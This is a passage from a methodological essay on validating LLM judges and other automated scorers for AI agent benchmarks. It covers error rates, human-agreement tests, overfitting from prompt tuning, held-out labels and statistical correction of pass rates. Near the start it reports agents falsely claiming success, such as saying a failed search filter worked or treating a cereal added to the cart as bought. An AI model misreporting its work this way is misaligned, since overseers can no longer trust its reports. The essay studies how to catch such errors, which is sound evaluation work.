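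Lù and colleagues also examined the judge's mistakes and found that it tended to accept the agent's account of its own work. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge counted this as a purchase.

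### Judges on phone tasks

The judges in that comparison ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 931 runs by agents operating Android phones, covering 289 tasks and 68 apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four labelling each one. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, and the annotators settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

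The team tested 30 judges, combining six ways of presenting a run with five underlying models. Their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge used Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots, and had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 85%. More elaborate methods from earlier benchmarks did no better overall, and sometimes did much worse.

Two of the weaker judges show how little information a single number gives. One used Qwen2.5-VL with the prompt from the SPA-Bench benchmark, and the other used GPT-5-mini with a method that splits each task into required steps.

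| | Qwen2.5-VL judge | GPT-5-mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 64% |
| Specificity | 60% | 94% |
| J | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Success rate it would report (true rate 53%) | 71% | 37% |
| Rank correlation with human success rates | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The two judges have the same J and similar accuracy, and they rank agents about equally well. Yet on the same runs, one would give a success rate nearly twice as high as the other. The difference seems to come largely from the underlying model. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that nearly every method got wrong. The Qwen-based judges had wrongly passed 71 of 78, often when the agent had ignored a condition such as choosing the "nearest" parking lot. The GPT-based judges had wrongly failed 30 of 48, most often because they focused on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier.

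The researchers then tested which measure best predicts whether a judge will be useful. They calculated success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, once from the human labels and once from each judge's verdicts. F1 best predicted a correct ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, and balanced accuracy best predicted small errors in the success rates, while precision predicted neither.

I don't think the F1 result contradicts Collot and colleagues, because F1 mainly causes problems when successes are rare, and 53% of these runs succeeded. Accuracy (0.89) and balanced accuracy (0.87) also predicted rankings almost as well as F1, and the differences are well within the margin of error.

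The phone study suggests that the web results about rules don't apply to every rule-based checker. On tasks from AndroidWorld, one of the study's six source benchmarks, the built-in rule-based checker agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time, more often than the three judges in the comparison. That checker inspects the state of the phone instead of comparing the wording of an answer, as the Maine rule does.

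### Is it enough to match people?

An accuracy of 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a person would be. Reviewers disagree about some records, so a natural criterion is to accept a scorer once it agrees with reviewers as much as they agree with each other.

This criterion is too easy to meet if the judge's agreement with the labels is compared directly with the agreement between two annotators. The best phone judge matched 90.9% of the labels, which several people had settled together, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs. The judge's figure is higher, but the annotators' figure compares two people who can each be wrong. If annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, 88.4% agreement implies that each is right about 94% of the time. On that assumption, the judge is still less accurate than a single annotator.

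The comparison is fairer when a person and the judge are scored against the same labels. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that operate desktop computers, using labels for each step of a run. The human scores come from reviewers who labelled the runs independently before seeing the annotators' work. On whether a step completed part of the task, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 94.3 and the reviewers 97.6 (on an F1 score averaged over "yes" and "no"). On whether that part of the task was possible, the judge scored 61.9 and the reviewers 91.6. The judge called 5.1% of cases impossible, compared with 15.3% in the human labels. An evaluator who looked only at completion would have concluded that the judge was nearly as good as a person.

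Statisticians have turned the criterion into a formal test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge is a better choice than recruiting another annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 records. The test then leaves out one person at a time and works as follows:

1. For each record, it counts how many of the remaining people agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person left out.
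2. It calculates how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. It checks whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's, after subtracting a small allowance from the person's figure because human labels cost more.

The judge passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people.

The test requires the same people to label every record, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of records with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The judge passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, raters in ProactBench reached an agreement of 0.69, so the panel that includes the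 judge would have to stay above roughly 0.66.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, and about 100 records were often enough. On the one dataset where the correct answers were known independently, eight of the nine judge set-ups at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. None of the datasets consists of agent runs, which take far longer to read and make it easier to miss something.

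Passing such a test is good evidence that a judge can replace one person on a panel. I don't think it is enough to justify letting the judge score an evaluation alone, for three reasons.

Human reviewers and the automated judge can make the same mistake. If both accept an agent's false claim that it applied a filter, they agree but are both wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every test that relies on human annotations.

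The test is also easier to pass when humans agree less with each other, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. A judge that answers at random can start to pass when human agreement falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which is still low for a question like whether an agent completed a task.

When five reviewers share the scoring, a harsh one and a lenient one partly cancel out, but an engine as harsh as the harshest reviewer scores all 10,000 runs that harshly. An audit of essay judges found differences in severity of this kind.

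### Thresholds from essay scoring

Essay scoring has had numerical thresholds for over a decade. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed guidelines for high-stakes tests, and as Casabianca and colleagues report, three of their criteria came into wide use:

- Agreement between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70, measured by correlation or by quadratic weighted kappa (a kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones).
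- This agreement should fall short of the agreement between two human raters by less than 0.10.
- The average engine score should differ from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The rough justification for 0.70 is that its square is 0.49, so at that correlation the engine accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. This is a convention for scoring essays, and it does not show that half is enough for other purposes.

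The invented engine fails by these standards. With only two possible scores, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa, so the engine's weighted kappa is 0.57, below the 0.70 threshold. Its pass rate is 54%, compared with 40% in the labels, a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations.

If an AI evaluator used these thresholds, a scorer could meet the 0.70 on one benchmark and miss it on a harder one without getting any worse, because kappa changes with the base rate. The limit on the average difference is also loose. When 40% of runs succeed, 0.15 standard deviations is a little over 7 percentage points, and the published scores of leading models often differ by less than that.

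The second criterion transfers better because it uses human agreement on the same material. Williamson, Xi and Breyer's broader framework also transfers better. It lists agreement with human scores as one of five kinds of evidence. The other four are whether the engine suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores hold up across tasks, and how they affect different groups of test-takers. In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a group of test-takers is a model or a family of models, and the WebArena results show what can go wrong there.

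An evaluator should write down the threshold before seeing the held-out results and apply it to the unfavourable end of the interval. If the requirement is a specificity of 0.70, then 84 out of 120 (exactly 0.70) doesn't meet it, because the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.61.

### How much error a claim can tolerate

How much agreement is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about the new model. The invented engine, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, is accurate enough to support some claims but not others.

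Suppose the claim is that model B succeeds more often than model A. If the scorer has the same error rates on both models, it will still tend to rank them correctly, but with a Youden's J of 0.60 the evaluator needs nearly three times as many runs as with a perfect scorer to detect the same true difference. Unequal error rates are a greater danger because they can create a difference where none exists. If both models succeed on 40% of tasks and sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but specificity is 0.70 for A's runs and 0.80 for B's, the scorer will report success rates of 54% for A and 48% for B. Better overall accuracy wouldn't remove this false difference unless it also closed the gap in error rates between the two models.

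Suppose instead the claim is that a model can do a certain task at all, perhaps a dangerous one. A person can read every run that the engine passes, so false passes only add to the reading. Missed successes are worse, because nobody reads the runs that the engine fails. If a model succeeds once in 500 attempts, the engine has a one in ten chance of marking that success as a failure.

When the verdicts are used in training, false passes may do the most harm, because they reward the model for bad work. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained two versions of a phone agent, each with a different judge. Both judges were 88.8% accurate, but one had a precision of 93.7% and the other 80.2%. The agent trained with the more precise judge had a best success rate 2.7 points higher on the easier tasks, but the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The researchers call the result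 suggestive.

The hardest claim to support is that a model almost never succeeds. The invented engine would report a success rate of about 30% for a model that always fails, so an evaluator couldn't use it to tell a true rate of zero from one of 2%. To claim a rate below 5% directly from the verdicts, an evaluator needs an engine with a specificity well above 0.95. Even with no false passes in calibration, the evaluator needs about 300 labelled failures to show with 95% confidence that the engine passes fewer than 1% of failed runs.

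## What goes wrong when the rules are tuned to records already seen?

When a scorer falls short of its threshold, people usually tune its rules again, often for several rounds on the same records. Its agreement with the labels nearly always rises. Part of the rise comes from rules that score more accurately in general and part from a closer fit to those particular records, but the new agreement figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

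The invented engine with a specificity of 0.70 passed 36 of 120 failed runs. Suppose the evaluator reads those 36 and notices that five contain the phrase "successfully applied the filter", although the filter had not worked. They add a line telling the judge to fail any run with that phrase. Specificity rises to 0.74, and the verdicts on the 80 successful runs stay the same because none of those runs contains the phrase.

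The rule fails no successful runs in these records, but it could still fail some in new ones. If one successful run in 50 uses the phrase, a sample of 80 successes still has a 20% chance of containing none (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). An evaluator who tries many such rules keeps the ones that cause no visible errors and drops the others, so after ten rounds the prompt contains several rules whose errors happen not to show up in these records. A line telling the judge to check the page itself and ignore the agent's description might fix the same five runs and would probably work better on new records, but both lines would get the same score on these records.

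Software can also run this loop. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that rewrites the prompt of a judge for code changes. In each of up to five rounds, the judge scores stored patches, a language model reads each disagreement with the labels and proposes edits, and another model call applies them. To limit overfitting (fitting accidents of the data), the system pairs every new reason to fail a patch with a reason to pass one, caps the prompt's length, and uses a separate set of records to choose which round's prompt to keep.

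### Twenty variants on one hundred records

Scores can become inflated even if nobody reads the records. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a judge's prompt, runs them all on 100 labelled records and keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose every version has the same true accuracy, 80%.

By chance, each version's score varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

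The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 80 + 1.87 × 4, or about 87.5%. (The exact binomial calculation gives 87.2%.) The evaluator would report an accuracy of 87% or 88% for an engine that is right 80% of the time.

Real variants are rarely independent. They often use the same model and share most of their wording, so they tend to get the same records wrong. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent, and it also shrinks as the number of records grows.

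| Labelled records | Expected best of 20, independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.5% | 85.3% | 82.4% |
| 400 | 83.7% | 82.6% | 81.2% |
| 10,000 | 80.7% | 80.5% | 80.2% |

A measure's effective sample size is the number of records it uses. Specificity uses only the failed runs. If 15 of the 100 records are failures and every version of the rules has a true specificity of 0.70, the highest measured specificity among 20 independent versions will average about 0.90.

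Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it applies to prompts even though the model's parameters never change, because the bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. The winning score is too high, but keeping the best-scoring version is still sensible because, if the versions differ in quality, it is more likely than the others to be a good one.

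Tuning a single threshold can have the same effect. One of the judges in *AutoRefine* gives each patch a weighted score, which a threshold turns into a pass or fail. With the threshold chosen on training records, the original prompt reached an agreement of 0.33 on the 85 test records, measured by Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. With the best threshold for the test records themselves, it reached 0.42. A team that chose the threshold on the test records without saying so would have reported 0.42 as the judge's agreement. Shahidi and colleagues reported it as the highest agreement the original prompt could reach with any threshold, to show that their rewritten prompt (0.60) had gained more than a change of threshold could explain.

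### Choices that nobody counts as trials

An evaluator could accurately count the prompts they tried and still end up with an inflated score. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why. A researcher who isn't fishing for a result looks at the data, makes a reasonable decision about whom to exclude or which groups to compare, and runs one test. With different data, they would have made a different decision that seemed equally reasonable. The usual error calculation assumes they would have run the same analysis on any data, so it understates the role of chance.

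Dropping awkward records is one such choice. AutoRefine includes a "teacher", a language model that reads each training record and its label, and removes the record if nothing available to the judge explains the label. Shahidi and colleagues also tried the teacher on 85 coding tasks whose labels came from hidden tests. It would have removed 12 of the 13 failures and none of the 72 successes, because the failing patches looked correct. Two teams of engineers, who weren't told the outcomes, reviewed 25 failures that the teacher had set aside. One team called 2 of them incorrect and the other called 3 incorrect.

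So an evaluator could remove such records in good faith, believing them unfair to the judge. The removal would raise the accuracy of a judge that passes everything from 85% to 99%, though it would still detect no failures. Shahidi and colleagues avoided this by letting the teacher remove only training records.

The choice of test set can matter just as much. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge for a system that turns questions into database queries. The judge's kappa was 0.04 on 234 cases it had flagged and 0.42 on 200 random questions. Some of that difference probably comes from how the first set was selected, since a judge's verdicts can't vary much among cases it flagged itself. The paper reports both figures, but an evaluator who chose between the two sets after seeing the results could describe the same judge as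 useless or moderately good.

Redefining success can remove errors without any change to the scorer. Suppose a scorer passes all 25 of the Django patches that break on numeric passwords. If the evaluator decides that numeric passwords are outside the task, those 25 passes no longer count as errors. The evaluator needs to choose between the lenient and strict readings, and between agreement measures, without knowing which choice favours the scorer.

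### Why some criteria need a look at the records

Writing all the rules before opening any records is only a partial defence, because people can't fully settle their criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), where they watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that builds automatic checks from the grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. They added new ones when they met unfamiliar mistakes, and reinterpreted old ones when an output didn't fit. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and conclude that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen.

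That study had only nine participants, but careful labelling projects work in much the same way. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had language models turn structured facts into sentences and rated how faithful the sentences were. Four annotators agreed on guidelines, discussed every unclear example and added each decision to the guidelines. They then rechecked all the scores using the finished guidelines. Otherwise, the early and late records would have been labelled by different criteria.

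*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written law exams, recommends a similar rule. The examiner fixes the rubric before grading. If a defect appears later, the examiner issues a new version and regrades every script on the changed criteria. Nagl also distinguishes two activities that are both called calibration. One is improving the instructions or examples, which can help a judge apply the criteria better. The other is adjusting the weights of the criteria until the totals match human scores. This changes the standard, so the examiner has to approve it.

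Reading records is therefore a legitimate part of writing the rules, but the same records can't also show that the scorer is accurate. For example, Dubois and colleagues broadened a refusal scanner's definition to cover runs where the model calls the task unsolvable. If the scanner now labels those runs correctly, that shows only that it can follow an instruction written with them in mind. To measure its accuracy on other unusual refusals, the evaluator needs records that nobody consulted when writing the criteria, labelled under the final version of those criteria.

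### The gap in studies of judge prompts

Kochelka and colleagues collected such records. They tuned the prompt for their judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 540 labelled outputs. After finalizing the prompt, they labelled another 108 outputs, and then tried the same prompt with four other judge set-ups. The figures below are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the human labels.

| Judge | 540 tuning records | 108 held-out records |
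|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (used for tuning) | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell by more than a third on the new records, and Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. The other judges did about as well on these records as before, so harder records alone can't explain the drop. Nobody had tuned the prompt around those judges' mistakes. Chance may account for some of DeepSeek's drop. Its rate of exact agreement fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, a difference too small to reliably distinguish from zero with only 108 records.

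Choosing DeepSeek would also have changed the study's main finding. The penalty for counterfactual input was 0.177 points on a five-point scale under DeepSeek, compared with 0.049 under Kimi K3, the main judge. The researchers chose Kimi partly because its result was stable on the held-out records. Those records are therefore no longer a completely independent test of Kimi, although with five candidates the effect is probably small.

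*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the gap for prompts that classify text, a task close to judging. One experiment used MIPROv2, a program that proposes instructions and selects among them by their score on a validation set. When that set had 16 items, the winning prompt's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 3.0 points for the other validation-set size. The paper attributes most of the excess to which items happened to be drawn, not to selection. On some of the 16-item sets, the starting prompt scored 17 points above its held-out accuracy before any selection. In three of ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and the program kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

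A small held-out set has the same weakness. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) divides 30 labelled answers into 20 for tuning and 10 for evaluation. This split was necessary because the tuning program copies labelled examples into the judge's prompt, and testing the judge on those examples would test it on answers it had already been given. But the improvement in alignment with human scores, from 0.80 to 0.86, was measured on only ten answers.

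Shahidi and colleagues ran into this problem when they retuned a judge for a newer version of a code-writing agent. They had 43 current records outside the training set, but they had used 26 of them to choose the final prompt. On the other 17, π rose from 0.16 to 0.51 (95% interval for the gain, 0.00 to 0.74). The old judge got 10 of the 17 right and the new one got 13. The gain was no larger on the 26 selection records, where the number right rose from 13 to 17. These results show no sign of overfitting, but 43 records could easily be too few to reveal it.

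Tuning often helps, but not always. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), rewriting the rubric improved results for four of five models on one collection of essays but only two of five on another. An evaluator needs held-out records to find out whether the tuning helped.

### Splitting records by task and model family

Evaluators can hold out records before anyone reads them, but a random split often makes the test too easy. Suppose four models, each from a different family, attempted the same 50 tasks, and the evaluator holds out 50 of the 200 records at random. For nearly every held-out record, the tuning set will then contain another model's attempt at the same task.

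If the evaluator reads one model's attempt and repairs the rule that rejected "Acadia National Park" when it appeared in a sentence, scoring of the held-out attempts at that task will improve as well. The repair then seems to carry over to unseen records, but it does nothing for the next task, whose rule may be too strict about something else. Nagl therefore advises splitting by task if the claim is about new exams, and Shahidi and colleagues split their benchmark this way.

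Models from the same family also resemble each other, since they may share phrasing and reporting habits. Keeping a whole family out of the tuning set stops the engine from relying on wording from the tuning records when it scores that family, but this gives only a first indication of how the engine will handle a new model.

If an evaluator with 200 records holds out both ten tasks and one of the four families, 120 records remain for tuning and only 10 are new in both respects. The other 70 share either a task or a family with the tuning set, so each can test only one kind of novelty. Ten records are far too few to estimate an error rate, so the evaluator will usually have to decide which kind of novelty matters more for the claim.

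Nested cross-validation makes better use of scarce labels. The evaluator divides the tasks into, say, five groups and sets one aside. They run the full tuning procedure, including every choice of prompt and threshold, on the other four, splitting those again to make the choices. The resulting scorer then scores the group set aside. After this is repeated for each group, every record has been scored once by a scorer that was not tuned on it.

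This produces five different engines, so the average score measures the tuning procedure, not the engine that the evaluator finally uses. The procedure also has to be automatic, because a program can start from scratch in each round, while a person can't forget a record they read in an earlier one. Nested cross-validation therefore suits a loop like AutoRefine's much better than tuning by hand.

### Rationing access to the held-out labels

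A held-out set loses some of its value each time an evaluator uses its results to decide what to do next. Even the overall accuracy can reveal the labels. If an evaluator can repeatedly submit verdicts on 100 records, they can change one verdict, see whether the accuracy rises or falls by one point, and learn that record's label. They can learn all the labels this way in a hundred submissions. Evaluators are unlikely to do this deliberately, but one who keeps every rule change that raises the held-out score is using the same information more slowly.

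A log of every version tried shows readers how many times the scorer was revised against records already seen before the reported version. It should list each version, the records it scored, the result and the reason for the next change, including changes to the labels and to the set of records. Readers can't use the log to calculate exactly how much this tuning inflated the reported result, because the inflation also depends on how similar the versions were. The log also can't include the choices an evaluator would have made if the results had looked different.

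It is safer to give the held-out labels to someone outside the tuning team, who reports only whether an engine met the threshold. Suppose the team may submit up to five engines and hears only "not yet" after each failure. Because every failure gets the same answer, the tuning data alone determine which engine comes next, and the held-out labels affect only whether the team makes another attempt. Requiring each engine to meet the threshold with a 99% interval instead of a 95% one is then enough to correct for the five attempts, and makes the interval about 30% wider. The drawback is that the team never learns which held-out records its engines got wrong, and it needs new labels if all five attempts fail.

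Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a more flexible scheme in *The Reusable Holdout*. A program sits between the evaluator and the held-out labels, and works like this:

1. The evaluator tunes freely on the training records and submits an engine.
2. The program calculates the engine's accuracy on the training records and on the held-out records.
3. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, which the evaluator already knew.
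4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the held-out set is finished.

The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold. This technique, which comes from research on data privacy, keeps any single held-out record from having much influence on an answer, so the evaluator can't learn enough about individual records to fit them. The researchers tested the scheme on data with random labels, where no method can truly exceed 50% accuracy. Repeated use of an ordinary held-out set made a classifier appear more than 60% accurate, while the reusable version kept the reported figure near 50%.

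That test used thousands of records. Suppose the threshold is four percentage points and an engine with a true accuracy of 80% hasn't overfitted. With 10,000 records in each set, chance almost never produces a gap that large between its accuracy on the two sets. With 100 in each, it does so nearly half the time, so false alarms use up the budget. A wider threshold would prevent this, but it would also miss most of the overfitting the evaluator wanted to catch.

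### Image classifiers and Kaggle contests

Reusing the same test sets for years has done less damage than many machine learning researchers expected. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure, and reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set, but the models ranked in much the same order, and each gain on the old set came with a slightly larger gain on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old set, later gains should have been smaller on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder photographs.

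*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found something similar in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of hidden labels, and the organisers ranked them at the end on another. Comparing the two sets of scores revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Some of the reasons also apply to scoring engines. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) showed that competing image models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how far selection can inflate the best score. Versions of a judge's prompt are probably at least as similar, so the correlated columns of the 20-variant table are more realistic than the independent column.

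The comparison doesn't hold for small sets of records. The standard ImageNet test uses 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and even the best of a million independent variants would gain less than one point by luck. With 100 labelled records at the same accuracy, the best of 20 variants would gain more than seven points. The Kaggle contestants also saw only their scores, whereas an evaluator who repairs a judge usually reads the misjudged records and their labels, then writes new rules about them. The contests provide no evidence about that kind of reuse, which preceded DeepSeek's fall from 0.555 to 0.350.

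### Validation sets in Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout, a tool that UK AISI developed with the software group Meridian Labs, shows how easily the same records can be used for both tuning and measurement. An evaluator stores a list of transcripts with the answers a scanner should give. Each time the scanner runs, Scout compares the scanner's answers with the list and displays the result. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, part of the tool's documentation, describes this as a feedback loop for developing prompts and calls the list a "rough heuristic" for seeing the effect of prompt changes.

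The match rate on past records can quickly show that a new prompt broke something that used to work. But if an evaluator edits the prompt until 95% of the answers match, that 95% isn't an independent estimate of accuracy, because it was the stopping rule. Dubois and colleagues mention optimisation programs that likewise change a prompt until it reaches a target on the validation examples.

The way people build these lists can raise the score further. *Validation* suggests reading transcripts and picking out good examples, which may leave out the confusing ones. Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, a later guide, also lets reviewers add labels while looking at the scanner's answer and explanation, and calls this a natural way to create cases. This is convenient for finding mistakes, but a reviewer who has read a plausible explanation may be inclined to agree with it. *Workflow* reports balanced accuracy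 instead of the simple percentage of matches, which accounts for unequal numbers of positive and negative cases but doesn't correct for reusing the same cases.

Dubois and colleagues validated the refusal scanner on 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. Its first F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998, and it chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. They noticed that the broader definition distinguished borderline cases better, but the first score was so high that a second could hardly show an improvement. The new definition may also have made some of the old labels wrong, so someone would need to recheck the labels of runs that ended with the model giving up before using them to judge the revised scanner.

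Scout lets an evaluator set aside some validation cases, either as a named split or in a separate file, and leave them out of every scan until the prompt is final. The results table records the scanner's version, the code version and the split each case came from, so saved scans can also serve as the log of variants. An evaluator can still scan the held-out cases early, but the saved results will show it.

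## How can known scoring errors be corrected in new results?

A frozen scorer still makes mistakes after an evaluator has measured them. But if the evaluator knows how often the scorer passes failed runs and fails successful ones, they can use those error rates to estimate from its pass rate how many runs really succeeded.

The invented engine passed 72 of 80 labelled successes, a sensitivity of 0.90, and rejected 84 of 120 labelled failures, a specificity of 0.70. Suppose it now scores 1,000 runs by a new model and passes 600.

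### From the pass rate to the success rate

Every run that the engine passes is either a success that it recognised or a failure that it missed. If *p* is the share of runs it passes and θ is the true success rate, then

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms with θ gives the earlier formula for the reported rate, *p* = (1 − specificity) + *J* × θ. Solving it for θ gives

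θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / *J*.

For the new runs, θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50. As a check, if 500 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, the engine would pass 450 of them and 150 of the 500 failures, for a total of 600, which matches the observed pass rate of 0.60.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that it fails when J is zero, because the pass rate is then the same whatever the true rate is.

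### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the new runs and from both error rates. With *n* new runs, *m*₀ labelled failures and *m*₁ labelled successes, its variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / *J*².

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
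| 1,000 new runs | 0.00024 | 25% |
| Specificity, from 120 labelled failures | 0.00044 | 46% |
| Sensitivity, from 80 labelled successes | 0.00028 | 29% |

Dividing the total by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.052, so the simple 95% interval is about 0.40 to 0.60. The usual interval for the uncorrected score, 0.57 to 0.63, is less than a third as wide. It excludes the corrected rate of 0.50 because it includes only chance variation in the new runs and is calculated as if the engine made no mistakes.

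Three quarters of the variance comes from the labelled records, so scoring an unlimited number of new runs would narrow the interval only to between 0.41 and 0.59. Unlimited labels with the same 1,000 runs would narrow it to between 0.45 and 0.55.

Treating the two error rates as exact gives that same 0.45 to 0.55, but they aren't exact. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises this shortcut in COVID-19 surveys, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several interval methods that use it. The simple interval above includes the uncertainty in the error rates, but it relies on a normal approximation that performs poorly.

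*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a refined version of the interval. It adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, makes a similar adjustment to the pass rate, puts the adjusted figures into the variance formula, and shifts the centre slightly. It also cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. The refinement makes little difference for the invented engine, where it gives 0.40 to 0.61, but it matters more when there are few labels or an error rate is close to zero.

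Lee and colleagues tested it in simulations with the same error rates as the invented engine, 1,000 new runs and 200 labels. Across 21 true success rates, the refined interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. At all but a few of those rates, the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate.

### How many labels, and of which kind?

For the same error rates and an unlimited number of new runs, Lee and colleagues give a case in which about 200 labels, half successes and half failures, produce an interval narrower than 0.1. This figure isn't a suitable general target, because the scorer in that case passes 30% of the new runs, the same share it would pass if none had succeeded. The corrected success rate is therefore zero, and cutting the interval off at zero removes its lower half. Even with that cut-off, the published formula gives a wider interval than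 reported, from 0 to about 0.13 with 200 labels, and about 360 labels are needed to reach a width of 0.1. In the worked example, where half the runs succeed, reaching that width would take more than 600 labels.

The split between successes and failures also affects the width. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best split:

labelled failures ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √κ × labelled successes,

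where κ is the share of failures that the engine wrongly passes divided by the share of successes that it wrongly fails. An evaluator should label more failures if the engine passes few of the new runs or is worse at recognising failures.

For the invented engine, κ is 0.30/0.10 = 3, and the rule divides 200 labels into 107 failures and 93 successes. Minimising the variance directly gives 121 and 79, almost exactly the evaluator's existing split. The rule differs because it assumes small error rates, but following it would widen the interval by less than 1%. The split matters more when successes are rarer. If the engine had passed 420 of the new runs, the corrected rate would be 20%. The rule would then give 141 failures and 59 successes, with a margin of error of 11.6 points, compared with 13.2 for an equal split.

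Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten successes and ten failures, estimate κ from these, and then set the two quotas. Because evaluators don't know whether a record is a success until they label it, they may have to label more successes than they need in order to fill the quota of failures. Looking for failures only among the records that the engine failed would be quicker, but it would leave out the false passes and overestimate the specificity.

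### What has to stay the same

The Rogan-Gladen formula takes only the two error rates from the labelled records, so those records don't need to have the same success rate as the new runs. This makes it suitable for old records, since a new model will rarely have the same success rate as earlier ones. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the success rate of the new runs at 50% and varied that of the labelled records from 25% to 75%. Of the corrections they tested, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

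Their claim that the method remains valid under such a shift depends on an assumption: the engine's errors depend only on the true outcome. For the invented engine, every failed run must have the same 30% chance of passing, whether the failure is obvious or subtle, whether the log is short or long, and whichever model produced it. (A weaker condition is enough in practice, which is that the average error rates come out the same in both sets.)

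Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets. The runs being scored can still differ, though. The WebArena judge probably didn't meet the assumption, since it raised one model's success rate by 19 points and a weaker model's by only 5. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could affect the errors, and they suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses.

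### Labelling some of the new model's runs

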